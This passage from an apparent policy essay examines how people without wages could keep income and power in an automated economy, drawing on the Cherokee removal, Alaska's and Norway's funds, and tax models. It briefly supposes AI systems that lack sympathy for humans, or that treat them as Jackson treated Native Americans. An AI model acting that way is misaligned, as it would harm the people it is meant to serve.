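Scholars also disagree about how much harm oil does. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries for much longer than earlier studies had and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Michael Ross and others reply that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies.

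The small Gulf monarchies are the worst fit for the theory that governments protect people in proportion to their usefulness. Citizens make up only about a tenth of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and foreigners do most of the work. Yet citizens get secure jobs, housing and land, while many foreign construction workers have few rights. Belonging to the right group matters more there than being useful, which should reassure human owners for as long as the government belongs to humans.

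### Retired people and others who don't work

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest it may be too fatalistic to expect governments to abandon people whose labour is worthless. Nearly every rich country already spends heavily on people who are old, disabled or destitute. Trammell and Ho explain how such a system can sustain itself. If one rich person cheats on his taxes, everyone else's taxes fund the courts that make him pay. The others keep paying partly because the same courts would make them pay if they stopped.

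Generous payments could also become cheaper relative to output. Suppose output is $80,000 per person and a quarter of the population receives $20,000 each, which costs 6.25% of output. If output rises tenfold and everybody receives $20,000, the cost falls to 2.5%. The payment would have to rise if food and energy became more expensive, but a rich economy could afford much more.

Retired people are the largest group of this kind, and many live partly off property they own. Younger workers could vote to take retirees' savings and cancel their pensions. They don't, for several reasons, some of which would not hold in an AI economy.

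Young people expect to grow old, so a 30-year-old who abolishes pensions would lose her own. But no AI system will become human, even if it fears becoming obsolete. The owner of a large robotics company probably doesn't expect to end up like our homeowner either.

Young people also care about their parents. The people who control AI companies have parents too, but their affection would protect only a few thousand households. Everyone else would have to depend on wider sympathy, and nobody can yet guarantee that AI systems would feel it or act as if they did. In the AXRP interview, Assadi declined to put much weight on the example of retired people, because human norms about the old may not apply to anyone else.

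Finally, an attack on pensions is hard to organise. It would take a party, a majority and cooperative judges. Older people are also more likely to vote, with about three-quarters of Americans over 65 voting in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25. These obstacles would remain as long as elections decide who governs, but they would shrink if a small group could run the country with AI officials, because the group would have fewer people to persuade.

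People with severe disabilities from birth are a better test than the retired, since no healthy taxpayer expects to become one of them. Rich countries support them anyway, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation. But these countries often limit what recipients may own, so a government can support people for decades without letting them build up much capital. The main American programme for disabled people with little income generally cuts off a single person who has more than 2,000 dollars in assets, not counting a home and a car, a limit set in 1989.

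A government can also stop honoring one unpopular person's claim without alarming everyone else. Ephraim Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, paid into Social Security for 19 years. In 1956 the United States deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s and stopped his pension, while other pensioners kept receiving theirs. The Supreme Court upheld the loss of his benefits in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), ruling that workers have no property right in their future benefits.

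Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people live on payments from the state, the state gains economic power over them just as they lose theirs over it. This is a reason to own assets instead of relying on benefits, and courts do protect property more strongly than benefits. However, the same government runs the courts, so owners still depend on it to enforce their rights.

### Power that comes from being able to disrupt

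Trammell and Patel question whether people need to be useful to have power. Workers can force concessions because production stops without them. But someone who contributes nothing to production may still be able to destroy a lot of it, and AI could give more people that ability. A disgruntled worker could threaten to release a virus unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year. Trammell and Patel don't recommend this, but they argue that since such threats are illegal rather than impossible, the law might be able to give people a safer way to disrupt the economy.

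They compare it to exercise. Physical work used to keep people fit, and when it disappeared, people who wanted to stay fit had to go to the gym. Similarly, citizens whose jobs once gave them influence might have to design another source of it.

People who lose their work don't have to lose their power, but a replacement for the strike would be hard to design. A strike needs thousands of people to agree, which prevents most reckless strikes, and the strikers can call it off. If each of 300 million people could cause serious damage alone, and one in a million was willing to do it for a bad reason, there would be 300 attacks. A safe replacement would have to let people interrupt production only if a large group of them agreed.

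People's power to disrupt the economy would also have to work against a government that wanted to stop them. Property law already gives owners some of this power, since a landowner may end a lease and lock the gate, but she loses it if the government sends robots to open the gate. Drago and Laine expect AI to improve surveillance and weapons enough that rulers could stop nearly any threat early. If they are right, people would need to secure their powers of disruption while governments still depend on people.

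### The Cherokee and the Supreme Court

The Cherokee had a legal right to their land, and the US Supreme Court upheld it. They lost the land anyway because the officials who could have enforced the ruling did not want to.

In the Treaty of Holston (1791), the United States guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not given up. In 1802, the federal government promised Georgia to obtain the Cherokee land there as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. It could keep both promises only if the Cherokee agreed to sell.

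President Thomas Jefferson hoped Native people would give up hunting for modern farming and part with the land they no longer needed. Assadi describes this plan as a bargain in which nobody had to lose, because farming would take far less land, perhaps a tenth as much. But in a private letter in 1803, Jefferson told the governor of the Indiana Territory that he would be glad to see influential Native people run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay what they owed.

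The Cherokee bought ploughs and spinning wheels and grew cotton, and the richest families ran plantations with enslaved workers. Around 1821 a Cherokee silversmith named Sequoyah completed a writing system for their language. The Cherokee Nation adopted a written constitution in 1827 and started a newspaper the next year. The nation owned the land in common, while families owned their houses, fields and mills. The land was worth more to the Cherokee once they had built farms, towns and a government on it, and they were still unwilling to sell.

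Georgia's legislature declared in 1827 that the land belonged to the state and that the Cherokee were only tenants it could remove at will. It then passed laws abolishing the Cherokee government and barring Cherokee people from testifying against most white people in state courts. A Cherokee farmer still owned his cattle, but he had little hope of convicting a white thief if his only witnesses were Cherokee. Miners and settlers poured in after prospectors found gold at the end of the 1820s.

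President Andrew Jackson told the Cherokee that he could not protect them from a state. In 1830 he signed the Indian Removal Act, which let him offer tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own.

The Cherokee turned to the courts. In 1830 Georgia convicted a Cherokee man, George Tassel, of a murder on Cherokee land. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case, but Georgia hanged him first. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Court refused to hear the nation's own lawsuit because the Cherokee were not a foreign state.

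They won in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832). Georgia had sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary, to four years of hard labour for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there and that the conviction was void. Georgia ignored the ruling and kept Worcester in prison until the governor released him in January 1833.

Jackson probably never gave the famous reply that Marshall had made his decision and could now enforce it, but he did write to a friend that the ruling was "still born" because the Court could not make Georgia obey. The ruling was directed at a Georgia court, not at Jackson, so he could let it go unenforced without technically defying an order.

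Georgia surveyed the Cherokee land and gave it to white citizens by lottery. In 1835 John Ross, the principal chief, came home from Washington to find strangers living in his house, which one of them had won.

That December a small faction without authority from the Cherokee government signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up all the remaining Cherokee land in the Southeast for 5 million dollars and territory in the West. Ross sent Congress a protest with thousands of names, but the Senate approved the treaty with one vote to spare. In 1838 soldiers began to round up the roughly 16,000 Cherokee still there. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 people died in the camps and on the journey.

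The treaties and the ruling made the law clear but gave officials no reason to confront Georgia's voters, who wanted the land. The Cherokee could not vote in American elections, and the federal government did not rely on them for taxes or soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that everybody could end up in this position. Our four owners would start out better protected because they are citizens who can vote. If their votes stopped mattering, a court ruling in their favour might protect them as little as Marshall's protected the Cherokee.

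Assadi blames removal on racist ideology and on the government having too few police to keep settlers out. He argues that it was a mistake even from the American point of view, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and fought harder. The war that began in 1835 over the removal of the Seminole from Florida gives this some support, since it lasted seven years and cost the government perhaps 30 to 40 million dollars. But the lottery winners got farms, and federal taxpayers paid for the war. A seizure that harms a country can still happen because it benefits the people who demand it. Assadi accepted in the AXRP interview that property rights would not make people safe from an AI that saw them as Jackson saw Native Americans.

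### Assets that can leave

Owners who can move their assets to another country have a protection that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill, because a government that takes too much will soon drive those assets away. The Cherokee lacked this protection because they could not move their fields.

Suppose a government wants as much revenue as possible and doesn't care what happens to the people it taxes. It can tax work, machines or land, each of which would earn 100 a year without tax. People work less as the tax rises, so at a tax rate t they earn 100 × (1 − t). Owners move two in every hundred machines abroad for each percentage point of tax, so the remaining machines earn 100 × (1 − 2t). Land can't be moved, so it earns 100 at any tax rate.

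| Source of income | Rate that raises the most | Tax collected | Left after tax in the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Machines | 25% | 12.50 | 37.50 |
| Land | 100% | 100 | 0 |

The owners of the machines also have another 50 of income abroad, before any foreign tax, while the landowner has nothing. Real governments are not this greedy, and real land earns less if nobody has a reason to look after it, but the difference explains why a government in need of money would target land first.

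Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital even more mobile. A factory is hard to ship, but its owner can build the next one somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its taxes, and she puts all her profits into the other. If capital earns 5% a year and doesn't wear out, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after a little over eight years. If it earns 30%, this takes about a year and a half. The shift is faster when equipment wears out quickly. If chips lose 30% of their value each year and the owner stops replacing them in the high-tax country, the chips there are worth about half as much after two years.

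Robot factories that need no local workers could relocate almost anywhere taxes are low. Trammell and Patel add that machines might eventually operate in space or in international waters, outside any country's jurisdiction.

Governments could agree on a common tax so that owners would not save money by moving their machines abroad. Trammell and Patel think such an agreement would be more necessary than it is now, but also harder to enforce. Today's tax havens have small populations and therefore small economies, so larger countries can punish them at little economic cost. In an automated economy, a haven that attracted enough machines might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

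If governments fail to agree, they will have to rely on taxing things that can't move, such as land. Natural resources earn only about 5% of income, so even a tax that took all of it would raise far less than the quarter or so of national output that American governments now collect. A landowner could therefore lose all her rent while the government was still short of money. To avoid the loss by selling, she would have to sell before buyers expect the tax, because the price of her land will fall as soon as they do.

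The bondholder can sell his bond in a minute and buy foreign shares. If he keeps it, he depends on a government whose tax base is leaving the country. The government might pay him with newly created money and let prices rise.

Trammell and Ho note that a shareholder's dividends still reach her if the company moves abroad, while benefits funded by taxing that company may not. An American shareholder would still owe tax, since the United States taxes its citizens on worldwide income. The record of her ownership also doesn't move with the machines, so a government could stop her income by sending an order to her broker, without having to find the machines. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves, much of it held at a depository in Belgium, though Russia still legally owned the assets.

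The homeowner can't move her house, but about two-thirds of American households own their homes, and politicians are aware of this. In 1978, when rising house prices had pushed up property taxes, Californians voted to cap the tax at about 1% of a home's assessed value and to limit increases in that value to 2% a year until the home is sold. A land tax that could ruin her would face opposition from voters like these, so she is fairly safe from it while elections still decide what governments do.

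## Compare ways to give people stronger claims

Voters may protect our homeowner's house, but about a third of American families don't own a home. Secure titles don't help people without property, so it matters how many people have none and what a government could give them.

### Who owns what

Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% hold no shares. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and they estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of these shares, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the poorest half own 1%. The coefficient would be 0.90 if everyone within each group held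 the same amount, but holdings also differ within each group, so the true figure must be higher.

The figure for people without shares is accurate. The Federal Reserve's survey of family finances found that 58% of households owned shares in 2022, directly or through funds, according to Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023). ConsumerAffairs' *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households* reports that this had fallen to 56% by 2025, which left 44% with none.

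The 25% figure looks too high. In the 2025 survey, the median net worth of the poorest quarter of families was $1,700, according to Money Talks News' *Americans' Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*. Only half of that quarter had less than this, so fewer than one family in eight can have had nothing. The survey counts cars as wealth, which may explain some of the difference. The 0.75 for wealth may be too low. Trammell and Patel first gave it as 0.83, and studies that use the Fed's survey usually find more than 0.8.

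These corrections make little difference to someone who has to live on income from property. Our shareholder's fund pays a 2% annual dividend, so $1,700 of shares would pay $34 a year. Among families that own shares, the median holding is $77,400, which would pay $1,548 a year. The median family has a net worth of $215,900, so each of our four owners is richer than most Americans.

Wealth inequality can also rise while income inequality falls. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that income inequality fell slightly over those three years. But the median wealth of the poorest quarter fell by more than half, while that of the richest tenth rose from about $4.15 million to $4.94 million. Share prices were rising, and Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the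 end of 2025.

The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of adults worldwide own about 2% of all wealth and the richest tenth own about 76%.

If all income went to capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for American incomes would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel say the highest coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They think the American figure could reach 0.95, because poorer people tend to own houses and richer people tend to own companies.

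### Five proposals

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that supports them.

| Proposal | Who holds title to the capital | Who can stop the payments | What the recipient can sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Any donor | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Private owners | The legislature | Nothing, though she might borrow against future payments |
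| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The legislature | Nothing |
| Universal basic capital | Each person | Company boards, or a government that freezes her account | Her stake, unless the law forbids it |
| Universal basic capital with switches | Each person | Anyone who can seize the equipment or disable the switch | Her equipment, unless the law forbids it |

Philanthropy could in theory last if owners punished anyone who stopped giving. Suppose ten people own all the robots, and each gains 100 a year by trading with the others. Each also gives 5 a year to the public, because the rest would stop trading with anyone who didn't. A single owner who stopped giving would save 5 and lose 100. But if all ten agreed to stop, each would save 5 and nobody would be left to punish them. Trammell and Ho know of no one who proposes relying on such an arrangement.

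Under a universal basic income, the government taxes the owners and pays everyone cash. Supporters include Elon Musk and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Growiec and colleagues say that no country has adopted one permanently, but that trials have generally found that it improves people's well-being and has little effect on how much they work.

A legislature can weaken a basic income without voting to cut it. If output rises tenfold and the payment stays the same, the recipient's share of output falls by 90%. Growiec and colleagues would tie the payment to total income from capital, but they expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases.

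The money could come from selling permits instead of from an ordinary tax. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, would have governments cap the production of robots and computing equipment, auction permits to build them, and share the proceeds among citizens. Growiec and colleagues treat this as a capital tax that is harder to evade, because a company has to pay before it builds.

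### What a public fund could pay

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns. Unlike a government that only taxes companies, a state with such a fund can vote as a shareholder, and it still collects dividends from a company that moves abroad. If the fund pays all its income to the public in equal amounts, each person receives

fund's share of all capital × capital share × average income

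A fund that owns 10% of all capital would pay each person 3% of average income when capital earns 30% of all income, and close to 10% when capital earns nearly all of it. If average income is $80,000, the payment rises from $2,400 to about $8,000. If the economy then grows tenfold and the fund keeps its 10%, the payment rises to about $80,000.

The fund can't keep its 10% of all capital if it pays out everything while other owners reinvest. Suppose capital earns 30% a year and the other owners reinvest five-sixths of that, so their wealth grows by 25% a year. A fund that reinvests nothing would own only 1.2% of all capital after ten years. To keep 10%, it must also reinvest five-sixths of its income, so it can pay each person only about 1.7% of average income. That is still 10% of what the average person spends. Anyone who promises people a tenth of a fast-growing economy should say whether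 they mean a tenth of its income or a tenth of its spending.

### Alaska and Norway

Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a permanent fund. The state owns the fund and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The constitution protects the money originally saved, but the legislature can spend the accumulated earnings by a simple majority.

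For decades politicians were afraid to cut the dividend. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the earnings on public services, and more than 80% said no. Then oil prices collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which fell from an expected $2,050 or so to $1,022. A state senator sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that residents had no right to the amount set by the formula in state law, because the legislature must approve the money each year and the governor may veto it.

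In 2025 Alaska's dividend was $1,000, less than a third of what the formula would have given. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but that bought about three times as much. Yet the fund held more than $80 billion in 2025, or roughly $110,000 per resident. The state now withdraws about 5% of the fund a year and spends most of that on schools and other services, so Alaskans still benefit from it, and they pay no state income tax. But cutting the dividend by $1,000 per person hurts a poor family much more than a rich one. Alaskans also lose the dividend if they move away for good.

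Norway's government invests its fund's money abroad and spends part of the return on public services instead of paying dividends to citizens. Trammell and Ho consider this closer to "universal basic services" than to a cash payment. By late 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. Under a 2001 guideline, governments should spend, on average, no more than the expected return after inflation, which they now estimate at 3%, or over $10,000 per person a year. The guideline isn't legally binding on parliament, but the main parties have broadly kept to it.

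Norway can maintain this restraint partly because it taxes wages and sales heavily. Alaska has neither an income tax nor a statewide sales tax, so the fund was the obvious source of money when oil revenue fell. If wages collapsed, most governments would be closer to Alaska's position.

Most countries couldn't copy Norway. Its fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, while Norway has fewer than one in a thousand of the world's people. Giving everyone in the world as large a stake per person would take more than 20 times all the listed shares that exist. The fund also has little power over companies, despite its size. In November 2025 it voted its stake of about 1% in Tesla against a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but shareholders approved it with more than 75% of the vote.

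### A stake for every person

Under universal basic capital, people own the assets themselves, so a governor could not veto their dividends the way Alaska's governor did. He would have to seize or freeze their property, and courts resist that more than they resist a budget cut.

Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by M. B. Garman in which large companies hand part of their shares to a public fund, which issues everyone an equal "supershare". The contribution could depend on how much a company sells in the country, so that the company could not reduce it by moving its headquarters or machines abroad.

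By a rough calculation, such a plan might give each of our four owners a stake worth about 41,000 dollars. The average American family has a net worth of 1.24 million dollars, according to ConsumerAffairs. If shares are 33% of that, the average family has about 409,000 dollars in shares, and 10% of all shares would come to about 41,000 per family. The homeowner, the landowner and the bondholder would give up nothing in return. The shareholder would lose 10% of her 400,000 dollars in shares, so she would come out about even. At a dividend of 2%, each stake would pay only about 820 dollars a year. The plan would have to be much larger to support anyone today, but the stake would matter more if companies came to earn most of the country's income.

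The United States already has a small version. A 2025 law gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 a one-off $1,000, which must stay in a low-cost fund of American shares until the child turns 18. At 6% a year, it would grow to about $2,900 by then. The child may then withdraw the money and spend it.

That last freedom is a problem for any plan meant to support people for life. Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their stakes, because otherwise the plan would soon stop reducing inequality. Two historical cases support their argument.

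In 1992 the Russian government began giving each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies, with the aim of making everyone an owner. People could sell the vouchers. Inflation was destroying their savings, and many sold for roughly the price of a few bottles of vodka. Others put their vouchers into investment funds that later collapsed. Managers and traders with cash bought vouchers in bulk and gained control of companies, while most people ended up owning very little. Voucher sales explain only part of the concentration of ownership that followed, because the largest fortunes owed more to later deals between the government and a few bankers.

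Congress had done the opposite for Alaska Natives in 1971. To settle their land claims, it gave 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new Native corporations and made about 80,000 people shareholders. The law barred them from selling their shares for 20 years, and Congress later extended the ban indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. Native shareholders still control these corporations. But dividends vary enormously among them, and children born after the law passed received no shares unless they inherited them or the corporation issued more. A permanent system would have to give each newborn a stake and take it back at death, or some families would hold many stakes and others none.

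A government could instead pay everyone cash and let those who want capital buy it. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why this might not be enough. People who grew up relying on wages might save too little or invest badly. Broad ownership might also protect people who own nothing, because a few rich owners with armies of drones would find it harder to dominate everyone. And a large fund could invest in private companies that accept money only from large investors. The first reason favours banning people from selling their capital, while the last favours a state fund over millions of small accounts.

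### Switches on the machines

Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme form of control in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment and has a device that can redirect, shut down or destroy it. They admit that this might sound cartoonish and that badly designed switches on essential infrastructure would be immensely dangerous. They offer it mainly to show what real control would look like. A shareholder whose dividends stop can complain or sue, but a citizen with a switch could stop production, as a striking worker does.

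The owner of one switch would have little bargaining power if the company had spare machines. If the company could replace a machine for 10, it would pay no more than 10 to have that machine switched back on. Citizens could demand much more if they switched off a tenth of all machines together and there were no spares. But then a hacker, a foreign army or a rogue AI system could also use the switches to stop the economy.

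Like a strike, a shutdown could require many owners to agree, and the design could limit how long it lasted. The owners would also need to know that the switches worked. An AI-run company would have a strong incentive to build its next factory without them. Trammell and Ho mention a milder form of control, in which minority shareholders could veto certain changes to company policy. A veto is less physically dangerous, but it works only if managers obey it, so the owners would again depend on courts, which the switches were supposed to make unnecessary.

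### Which policies reduce inequality

Growiec and colleagues compare policies in an economy where AI does all the essential work. As nearly all income then goes to physical capital, inequality in income comes to depend on who owns it. They express this with variances, but the Gini coefficient gives a simpler formula:

Gini of income = (1 − s) × Gini of capital

Here s is the part of capital income that everyone shares equally. The formula is the same whether people own that part themselves or the government taxes it and pays it out. If capital has a Gini coefficient of 0.75, sharing 10% of its income brings the coefficient for income down to only about 0.68, still above South Africa's record. To get back to today's 0.42, people would have to share 44%.

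The table gives the conclusions of Growiec and colleagues, assuming that the government pays out the proceeds of each tax equally.

| Policy | Effect on inequality of income | Effect on inequality of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Reduces it | None |
| Permits to build computers and robots | Reduces it | None |
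| Tax on land or energy | Reduces it less reliably | None |
| Tax on consumption | Reduces it less reliably | None |
| Tax on AI software | Fades as software's share of income shrinks | None |

A labour tax fails because it would raise too little. If wages are 1% of all income, even a 100% tax on them would raise only that 1%, and it would take the money from people who mostly own little.

The model of Growiec and colleagues doesn't include land, so the case against relying on land is less direct. They expect a land tax to work much like a capital tax in the long run. But as long as natural resources earn no more than 5% of income, s would be at most 0.05 and the Gini coefficient would fall only from 0.75 to about 0.71. Trammell and Patel note that governments could raise more by taxing urban land, since people pay to be near one another and can't easily move a whole city. The extra revenue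 would shrink if companies no longer needed to be near people.

A consumption tax could work well while wages are still falling, because it doesn't penalise saving. It would raise much less if AI systems used a large part of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. Trammell and Patel point out that sharing the revenue equally also wouldn't stop the richest savers from gradually acquiring all the capital, so they favour taxing capital at rates that rise with wealth.

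Growiec and colleagues describe where incomes end up in the long run and deliberately leave out how people would respond to each policy. Their comparison is therefore better evidence about which taxes would still raise revenue than about how high to set them.

### Slower growth and capital flight

Taxing capital discourages saving. Trammell and Patel think this would do more harm in an automated economy than it does today, because growth would come from reinvestment in machines rather than better technology for workers. A tax that reduced saving would then lower the growth rate.

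Suppose there is $100,000 of capital per person, earning 30% a year. Its owners reinvest five-sixths of what they keep after tax. The government pays out the tax revenue equally, and the recipients spend it all.

| Tax on capital income | Yearly growth | Payment per person in the first year | Payment per person after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5% | 3,000 | 174,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 6,000 | 230,000 |
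| 40% | 15% | 12,000 | 196,000 |

A 40% tax pays twice as much as a 20% tax at first, but after about 16 years it pays less. People with no other income would be better off with any of these taxes than with none, and those who can't live on 6,000 dollars would have good reason to want the higher rate now. A public fund that reinvested part of the money instead of paying it all out would reduce the conflict between higher payments now and higher payments later.

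Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances especially heavily and adding to small ones, perhaps starting with a bonus for every baby. They cite research suggesting that around half of the money people leave behind is unspent because they died earlier than planned. Taxing inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than taxing the living would.

A single transfer of shares to the public wouldn't discourage saving either, if investors had not expected it and believed it would never happen again. But they might find it hard to believe that it wouldn't be repeated.

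High taxes also give owners a reason to build their next machines in another country. Shares that the public already holds don't create this problem, but a government that demanded new shares every year would drive companies away much as a tax would. Garman's plan to charge companies according to their local sales could help as long as people in the country still had money to spend. But an AI-run company that sold mainly to other AI-run companies could avoid the charge by selling elsewhere.

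### Power in the hands of the state

A government could go further than a public fund and own all the capital. Trammell and Patel note that this need not mean central planning, since AI-run firms could still compete and set prices while the state collected their profits and paid everyone an equal income. They argue that the main reason to keep private property in such an economy would be to spread power, because a state that owned everything could distribute income just as equally.

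It is a strong reason, because a government that pays everyone's income can threaten to stop paying its opponents. If it also owns every company, nobody else can offer them a living. A fund that owned 10% of capital would be much less dangerous, but its managers could still reward friendly companies or vote for directors the president liked. Norway limits this risk by investing its fund abroad, which would be impossible for a fund owned by the whole world.

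Universal basic capital spreads ownership more widely, but it doesn't necessarily spread control. If one public manager votes everybody's shares, the owners have little more say than Alaskans have over their state's fund. People could instead choose among several independent funds, or vote their own shares with an AI adviser's help. Trammell and Ho point out that coordinating millions of small shareholders is difficult, and that an active state fund answerable to voters might give people more influence than scattered shares that nobody votes.
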